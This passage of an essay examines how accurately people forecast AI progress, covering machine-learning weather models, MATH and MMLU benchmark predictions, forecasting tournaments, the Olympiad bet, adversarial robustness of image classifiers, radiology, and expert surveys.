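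GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier at longer ranges. To check whether this explained its lead over HRES, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount minimized each one's error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring accounted for little of its advantage. But its forecasts were still too smooth for some uses, which Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* as a typical fault of the first generation of models.

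ECMWF's remedy was to train a model to produce an ensemble and score all of its forecasts together. For forecasts *x*ᵢ and an outcome *y*, the basic form of the score is

average of |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − ½ × average of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

and lower is better. In the example of the two towns, an ensemble of two forecasts, one of 30 and one of 0, scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 for either town, whatever happens. Two blurred forecasts of 15 score 15. The model now does better by producing distinct, possible outcomes.

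The evidence on extreme weather is mixed. GraphCast predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones significantly better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. It was also better at identifying unusually hot weather five and ten days ahead, but HRES was better at 12 hours. ECMWF's own machine-learning model accurately predicted a snowfall on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025 four days in advance. Such snowfall occurs there about once in a hundred years, so the model's training data contained few or no similar events. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that the model's developers chose. Pinnington and colleagues say that the model still predicts small-scale extremes poorly, which they attribute to training on squared error.

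Climate change has so far been less of a problem for learned weather models than Dueben and Bauer feared. A version of GraphCast trained only on data up to 2017 remained competitive with HRES in 2021, and training on more recent years improved it further. But four years is a short test, and models can't be retrained on weather that hasn't happened yet.

The models' reliance on conventional starting conditions has changed least. A network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere needs the current one as input, and in ECMWF's daily operations the physics-based system still supplies it.

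### ECMWF's own model

ECMWF ran several outside models, including FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, alongside its own forecasts. It also built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF began testing AIFS four times a day in October 2023, ten months after the GraphCast paper, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

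AIFS has the same three stages as GraphCast, but its processor is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 and then on several years of its own operational analyses. It also added simple physical limits, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative, which improved the rainfall forecasts. This somewhat supports the view that physical constraints help, although GraphCast had beaten HRES without including them in its training score.

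AIFS entered regular service on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF, which built the model, it was the first global machine-learning model in the operational forecasts of an international weather centre. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An update in August corrected a fault in the rainfall forecasts.

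On 1 July 2025, ECMWF also began regularly using an ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts at a time. A later assessment in the centre's newsletter found that machine-learning forecasts outperformed physics-based ones for many variables and changed less from one run to the next.

ECMWF began running the second version of AIFS on 12 May 2026, when it also upgraded its physics-based system. The new AIFS added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reported that the single-forecast version was better at both than the upgraded physics-based model. ECMWF also stopped running the outside models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora. Air movements in the new AIFS are more realistic, but ECMWF found that this did not lead directly to better scores.

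The two systems had to change on the same day because the old AIFS ensemble became less accurate when it started from the new physics-based analysis. ECMWF therefore trained the ensemble's successor further on data from the upgraded system. The new ensemble is not trained directly on observations, and its grid spacing is about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for the physics-based model. ECMWF continues to develop both systems and plans the next physics-based upgrade for the second quarter of 2027.

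## Mathematical problem solving, 2021–2026

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score than those about Go, protein structure and weather, which were mostly remarks in interviews, blog posts or papers and rarely came with probabilities. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predictions of the best AI scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and it reached 50.3%.

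### MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt's own group had built the benchmark, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. In one easy problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the system must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colors. A program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit and a good solution with a slip at the end gets none.

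Six university students each had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, solved 18 and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

The language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and making them larger hardly helped. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At this rate, a model would need about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10^35 parameters, to score 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure, called it impractical, and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms "from the broader research community". They also found that models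 did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering.

This forecast extrapolated a trend over model size instead of time, from a few small models with the same kind of training. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that other groups might find something better, but they had no way to estimate when.

Steinhardt's other main benchmark was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school topics to professional exams. Random guessing gives about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reported 43.9% for GPT-3.

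### The forecasts of August 2021

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They had to give a probability distribution for each June from 2022 to 2025, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates.

For MATH, the generalist forecasters Steinhardt was paying predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The specialists closest to the problem expected less. Steinhardt found the last figure surprisingly high and wrote at the time that he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Another researcher had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

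In June 2022, the results for both MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was 67.5%. Their predictions were only slightly too low for a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat too high for one that tests image classifiers against deliberate tampering.

The two large errors arose differently. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the June forecast by December 2021, with 60.0%, and its successor Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. On MATH, the best published score was 6.9% until Google announced its 50.3% within about a day of the deadline at the end of June. If Google had waited until July, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

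Published scores, however, were a poor guide to what existing systems could do. Google also tested OpenAI's newest public language model, which scored 19.1%. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 overview of these forecasts from Planned Obsolescence, reports that Hypermind's forecasters had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. A model that could score almost 20% was already available for anyone to test.

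### Was the contest at fault?

The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or an average of about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, so those who were very unsure could not always express their full uncertainty.

Steinhardt had other forecasts with fewer of these problems. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using any distribution they liked. The score of 50.3%, reached four years earlier, was already at about their 75th percentile for 2026. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster, had expected slower progress than the other participants in the Hypermind contest. He later wrote that with a better interface he would have given high scores more weight, but that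 the result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

A reader of Steinhardt's review argued that a careful forecaster could have put the chance of even an 80% score on MATH above 5%, because researchers had tried very few methods on it by the summer of 2021 and scores often rise steeply in a benchmark's first year. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to making this argument only afterwards. The criticism of the narrow ranges is fair, but one example chosen in hindsight does not establish how often such rises occur.

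### How Minerva solved the problems

Google's model was called Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how they built and used it:

1. They started with PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained. The largest version had 540 billion parameters.
2. They trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Programs that prepare web pages for training usually strip out formulas, so the researchers wrote one that kept them.
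3. They began each prompt with four solved problems, which led the model to write out its own steps before giving an answer.
4. They had the model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer.

The last step is majority voting. Suppose the model finds the right answer to a problem in 35% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong attempts are usually split among different answers. It does not help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

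| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the additional training raised the score by about 25 points, and voting added another 17. The number of parameters mattered much less. With a single answer per problem, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had about sixty times as many parameters. With voting, the smallest Minerva scored twice what Hypermind's forecasters had predicted. The comparison between sizes is not quite fair, because Google gave the smaller models more of the additional training and 256 attempts at each problem. Even so, the extrapolation to 10^35 parameters failed because it assumed that researchers would not change the training or the way models answered.

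Most of the method was public by the spring of 2022. Other researchers had published papers on step-by-step solutions in 2021 and 2022, and one on majority voting in 2022. OpenAI and others had shown in 2021 that training on specialized material improved results in mathematics and programming. Lewkowycz and colleagues named the training data as the main novelty of their paper. But a forecaster in August 2021 could not have read all of this work, and the evidence then available on step-by-step answers was misleading. By May 2022 there was good reason to make a much higher forecast, although nobody outside Google could have known that one team had combined these techniques and would publish before the deadline.

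Minerva fits both explanations of forecasting errors. The published score did not change for more than a year and then rose by 43 points, so progress was certainly uneven. It is harder to say how much the forecasters overlooked Google, because few of them explained their reasoning.

### A more careful forecast for 2023

Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, spending an hour on it with his research group. He published the reasoning in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), where he used several methods to forecast performance on the MATH benchmark.

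He first listed possible improvements to Minerva. A better way of choosing among its answers might add 8 points, since the 62-billion-parameter version had produced a correct solution among its 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems. More training data might add 5 points, better general training 4, and better prompts 3 to 5. Not all of this would happen, so he expected a gain of about 21 points if a large organization tried.

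He then calculated that MATH scores, which had risen by nearly 3 points a month since the benchmark appeared, would reach about 85% by June 2023 if they kept that pace. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first large gain, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier rate, which gave a forecast of 71%.

He also estimated how often other researchers would publish something relevant. He counted six leading language-model papers since early 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in a year is

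*e*^(−*r*) = *e*^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none in a given year. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be about 6%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, because a quiet year for one would probably be quiet for the other. The calculation was rough, but it accounted for progress at every large laboratory rather than just one.

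His final median was 73%, with an 80% chance that the score would be between 55% and 90%. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. OpenAI had achieved it by training GPT-4 further on mathematics.

| Date | Hypermind forecast, August 2021 | Forecasts made in mid-2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | Steinhardt 73%, Metaculus 74%, Hypermind 64.1% | 69.6% |
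| June 2025 | 52% | Metaculus 88% | 94.8%, already by January |

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, raised their estimate for 2023 further as the date approached. The closing median for the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. This was slightly too optimistic. The figure for January 2025 comes from another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

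The contest's rules also affect how good these forecasts look. OpenAI's researchers beat majority voting by about 10 points with another method of choosing among answers, but the result did not count because they had trained the method on data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs. The rules excluded that too, because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possibilities. Steinhardt's range was wide enough to include either score, but a forecaster with a narrow range around 70% would have been right partly because the rules excluded these methods.

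On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82% and the result was 86.4%, from GPT-4. Hypermind's forecasters did worse. Their median in July 2022 was only 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out that existing models had almost made it obsolete. DeepMind's Chinchilla had the best overall score, but Google's Minerva was 20.1 points better in science and mathematics, which made up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would have scored

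67.5 + 20.1 × 19 ÷ 57 = 74.2%

The forecasters thus expected less in a year's time than two groups had already achieved between them. This is very direct evidence that they neglected other people's work, although nobody had yet built a model combining what the two groups had done.

One participant in the Hypermind contest stayed out of its MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other participants were predicting a number that OpenAI already had, as outsiders in late 2015 were predicting a result in Go that had already been achieved.

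Steinhardt's forecasting had improved greatly in a year, and he credited formal practice. His earlier impressions had come from informal conversations, but this time he wrote down numbers and reasons. However, he had also just seen the jump in performance, and two good forecasts are weak evidence that practice made the difference.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

During the same months, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, brought together a larger group of 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for persuading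 others as well as for accuracy.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI: results on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading-comprehension test), and the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the IMO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

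| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. One mistake about language models could therefore produce all four errors, which makes the table closer to a single large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

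In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 too low, at 55%. The typical forecast in that stage dates from July 2022, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%, so they left less than five points for two years of further progress. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva, and thought some of them might have run out of time. Their later forecasts were higher, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner, because it was released close to the first deadline.

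Expertise helped less on the tournament's other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both groups overestimated how fast climate technology would improve. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not reflect a general habit of expecting little change.

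Two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well. The result does not show that extrapolation would have predicted the AI outcomes, since some of them, such as an Olympiad gold medal, had hardly any earlier trend to extend.

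### A bet on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano, who graded some of the answers to Hanson's survey, had made a prediction about the Olympiad before the tournament began. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt, and looked for a question on which their predictions differed. Christiano set out their positions in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

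The stake was reputation, measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival for giving twice as high a probability to what happens. If the gold medal came, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

and if it did not, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had put more probability on the less likely outcome. But both thought that outcome unlikely, so winning the bet did not make his forecast a good one. Some readers were more confident. One gave it 30%, and another believed most people working in deep learning would go above 16%.

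Christiano had looked at past problems before settling on his estimate. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. He thought a program could already solve most of the geometry problems by mechanical calculation, as well as some inequalities and equations. These might be enough for a gold medal in a lucky year, and there would be four chances. He put the probability of a program solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at only 4%.

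A juror from another advanced competition thought the gap between the two probabilities should be wider. Two geometry problems would give a program 14 points, and it would then need only a few easier problems to come close to gold. In 2015, five of the six problems were of types that suited a specialized program. The discussion was about systems designed for particular types of problem. Hardly anyone considered language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English, which were the systems that eventually succeeded.

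Christiano warned against reading too much into the bet. He had never worked on theorem proving, investment in it had been low, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He generally thought that progress is smooth where many people are competing, and he did not think this subfield tested that view. He still said in advance that losing would change his mind, perhaps raising his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%.

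### Gold-level scores in July 2025

Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 of the 42 points. Its systems were more specialized than those of the following year and took longer than human contestants are allowed. The result showed anyone following the subject that a strong group was working on the problem and had come close to gold. A public prediction market on Christiano's bet then put the chance of gold by 2025 at 69%.

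The market's probability was lower by the next Olympiad. It was about 50% a week beforehand and fell to around 26% as no company announced an attempt. Traders also had reason to think the models were not good enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's best public models, earned only about 31% of the points in an independent test on the 2025 problems.

OpenAI announced on 19 July that an unreleased model had scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model two days later. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

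Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered the Olympiad. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs, and all three had to agree on each score. In an announcement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI said its model had worked under exam conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

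*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes the methods the two companies disclosed. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions at once and combines them. Google trained the model by reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other multi-step problems, and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about the Olympiad. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning and let its model work for hours, but said it had used only general techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad.

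Olympiad proofs are harder to train on than MATH problems because they have no single final answer. On MATH, a program can check whether a model's answer matches the correct one, such as 2/3, and reward the model during training. An Olympiad proof can run to several pages, and an expert may need hours to grade it. OpenAI said it had found a way to train models on such tasks but did not explain how. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that Alexander Wei had taken an idea few believed in and used it to get a result fewer thought possible. Wei had earlier predicted that models would score 30% on MATH by that month.

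Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, explained why the scores are hard to compare with those of students. He said that a student below bronze level might reliably win gold if the team had several days for each problem, worked together and submitted only the best of six solutions. He declined to comment on any AI result whose method had not been public before the competition. His warning applies more to OpenAI than to Google, because OpenAI chose its own graders. But the official graders of Google's proofs confirmed only that they were correct, and did not establish how much computing power produced them.

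These doubts matter little for the forecasts, which were about whether a machine could do this at all. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

Forecasters almost certainly knew about Google and OpenAI by 2025, but traders in the market seem to have taken the companies' silence as a sign that nobody was trying. Some of their doubt was about whether a capable company would enter at all. Public tests were also a poor guide, because they measured models weaker than the ones the companies had in private. The tests may also have understated what the public models could do, since another team soon reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems with a longer series of prompts.

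### Harder benchmarks

By 2025, MATH was no longer useful for comparing the best models, and researchers moved to harder benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI had commissioned one of these, FrontierMath, a collection of original problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest problems are at the level of mathematical research.

A year-ahead forecast for FrontierMath was more accurate than the long-range forecasts for MATH had been. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median FrontierMath forecast in a survey about 2025 "basically right".

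## Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Progress in Go, protein structure prediction and competition mathematics drew attention partly because it surprised people. When a benchmark score rises about as much as forecasters expected, or less, hardly anyone writes about it. A list of surprises is therefore poor evidence of how often forecasters are wrong, or in which direction.

Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would underestimate progress often enough to fill such a list. If they made 200 forecasts with 90% intervals, about twenty outcomes would fall outside the intervals, about ten of them on the high side. Someone who collected only those ten would wrongly conclude that the forecasters habitually underestimate progress.

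A fairer test uses questions that were chosen in advance and all graded. Even then, the average size of the errors can mislead, because the best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall. When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but as much as 87.3 points too low.

### Adversarial robustness

The contest that produced the 12.7% forecast also included a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress. It measures adversarial robustness, an image classifier's ability to resist small changes designed to mislead it. The forecast for the end of June 2022 was 70.4%, but the best score was 66.6%.

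The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. An attacker may change each color value in a photograph by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people usually don't notice. The score is the percentage of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. An ordinary classifier that labels 94.8% of the original photographs correctly scores 0% under attack.

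The main defense is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the training images and the classifier learns the right labels for the altered versions. The aim is to find the weights that minimize the average, over all training images, of

max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* a permitted change, *f* the classifier and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer. The program looks for the worst change in about ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the penalty. This makes a round of training about nine times as expensive as usual.

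RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lowers a defense's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

| Publication date of the defense | Best score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The best score in June 2022 matched an entry from March 2021, five months before the forecasts, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. Hypermind's forecasters expected slower gains than in 2018–2020, but progress slowed even more than they expected. Forecasts err in this way when progress follows an S-curve and nears its top, although the top here was well below 100%.

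The subfield had a strong entrant. DeepMind researchers produced both the October 2020 and March 2021 entries, and the first raised the best score by about five points. That was a good result, but much smaller than the 43 points that Google's Minerva gained on MATH.

One reason is that larger models and more data helped only slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect artificial images, it is

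loss = *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β* + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the error that remains however large both become. The formula helped them choose an efficient combination of size and data, which produced the record of 73.7%. It also implied that scores would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations. That would keep 25,000 of the best processors busy for about 3,000 years.

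Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar calculation for MATH, and new methods beat its projection within sixteen months. The robustness calculation could fail in the same way, since it also assumes that methods won't change. But no new method had beaten its projection by April 2026, when the 2024 model was still first on RobustBench.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. Three members of the research team labeled the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best model and got about 64% right on average. If they had also labeled the other 7,371 correctly, they would have scored about 90.5% on the whole test. The team judged 727 of the photographs invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without these, the model's score rises to 7,371 ÷ 9,273 = 79.5%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but their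 result agrees with the ceiling in the formula.

A new defense must also withstand any attack people can devise, so apparent jumps tend not to last. In 2021, a defense scored 71.3% on AutoAttack, slightly above the forecast for June 2022. Images designed to fool a related model lowered its score to 64.2%. A defense from 2024 fell from 75.3% to 73.1% in a similar way, and four older ones on the leaderboard now score below 2%. *Position* (2025), a paper critical of research on such attacks, attributes much of the slow progress to weak testing.

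Defended classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which gives companies less reason to invest in them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that defended classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 under these rules were on average 12 points less accurate than the best undefended one. None of the 98 models in that comparison was newer than 2024. Research on attacks has largely moved to language models, so the score may have stayed flat since 2024 partly because fewer people are trying to improve it.

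### Hinton's forecast for radiology

Levy, who knew computer Go, had overlooked an outsider. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, made the opposite mistake by expecting too much of his own methods in a field that wasn't his. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

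He was partly right about reading images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones instead of the usual two. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the clinics found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial compared radiologists who used the software with radiologists who didn't.

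The forecast was much worse as advice about jobs. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and was using over 250 AI models.

Mousa cites an estimate that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also choose which scans to order, talk to patients and advise other doctors. Much of the software that reads scans looks for a single problem in a single kind of scan, and its accuracy can drop at a hospital with different equipment or patients. A program can therefore beat radiologists on a test without being able to replace them.

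Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on the broader claim, which is harder to defend than the one about image analysis.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasters did better on several benchmarks in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

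| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (1 = a reference solution by experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

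These forecasters were looking only about a year ahead, but that can't fully explain their results. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH score by almost 38 points when looking ten months ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those under a year.

Extending past trends helped some respondents. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations people gave and concluded that the Cybench forecast was low partly because respondents neglected the existing trend. But for SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores rise quickly in the steep middle of an S-curve and predicted a score close to 90%, which was too high.

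Forecasts based on an exponential trend were also too low for revenue. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

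Selection may have mattered more. AI Digest recruited people mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unlikely to expect slow progress. But the people in that half were slightly less accurate than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Following AI closely may have helped more than optimism, but nobody asked a comparable group of outsiders the same questions.

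The survey's combined forecast of 40% was close to the result partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, which was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

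The organizers of the Cybench forecast told respondents that the best score was 35%. They had missed a score of 45% that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured with OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents predicted a gain of 27 points. If they had added that to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking, so they misjudged what other groups would report as well as what those groups could do.

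The OSWorld comparison is looser than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, got much worse results when he asked his readers for 90% intervals on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

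### Larger surveys of experts

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts used to check Hanson's results also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Katja Grace organized the survey, and 352 experts responded. In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded the median forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that six milestones had arrived early and six had arrived late or were overdue. The experts had predicted the history essay for 2023, and Alexander counted it as done that year.

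The errors were also small compared with the experts' uncertainty. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that a program would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but none had.

This record is weaker than it looks, because fifteen of the milestones had median dates after 2023 and had not yet happened, so they could not count as late. Some of those dates were also far too distant. The experts expected that a program would not match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, until 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The solutions were already public, which makes the test weaker, but the date forecast in 2016 still looks about 26 years too late.

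Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different experts. When Alexander graded the new answers, nine milestones had arrived early and none late, but none could have been late yet because every median date was still in the future. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, which is stronger evidence against the forecasts than the count of early arrivals.

Systems had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. The experts may have thought they had misunderstood the question, since surveys do not usually ask when something will happen if it already has. That explanation doesn't apply to five other milestones, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

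Alexander suspected that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. If so, after six years their predicted dates should be six years later. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between that pattern and no change. The good results of the 2016 survey may therefore have been partly luck. In 2022, there was also almost no correlation between the tasks that experts expected soonest and those that systems mastered first.

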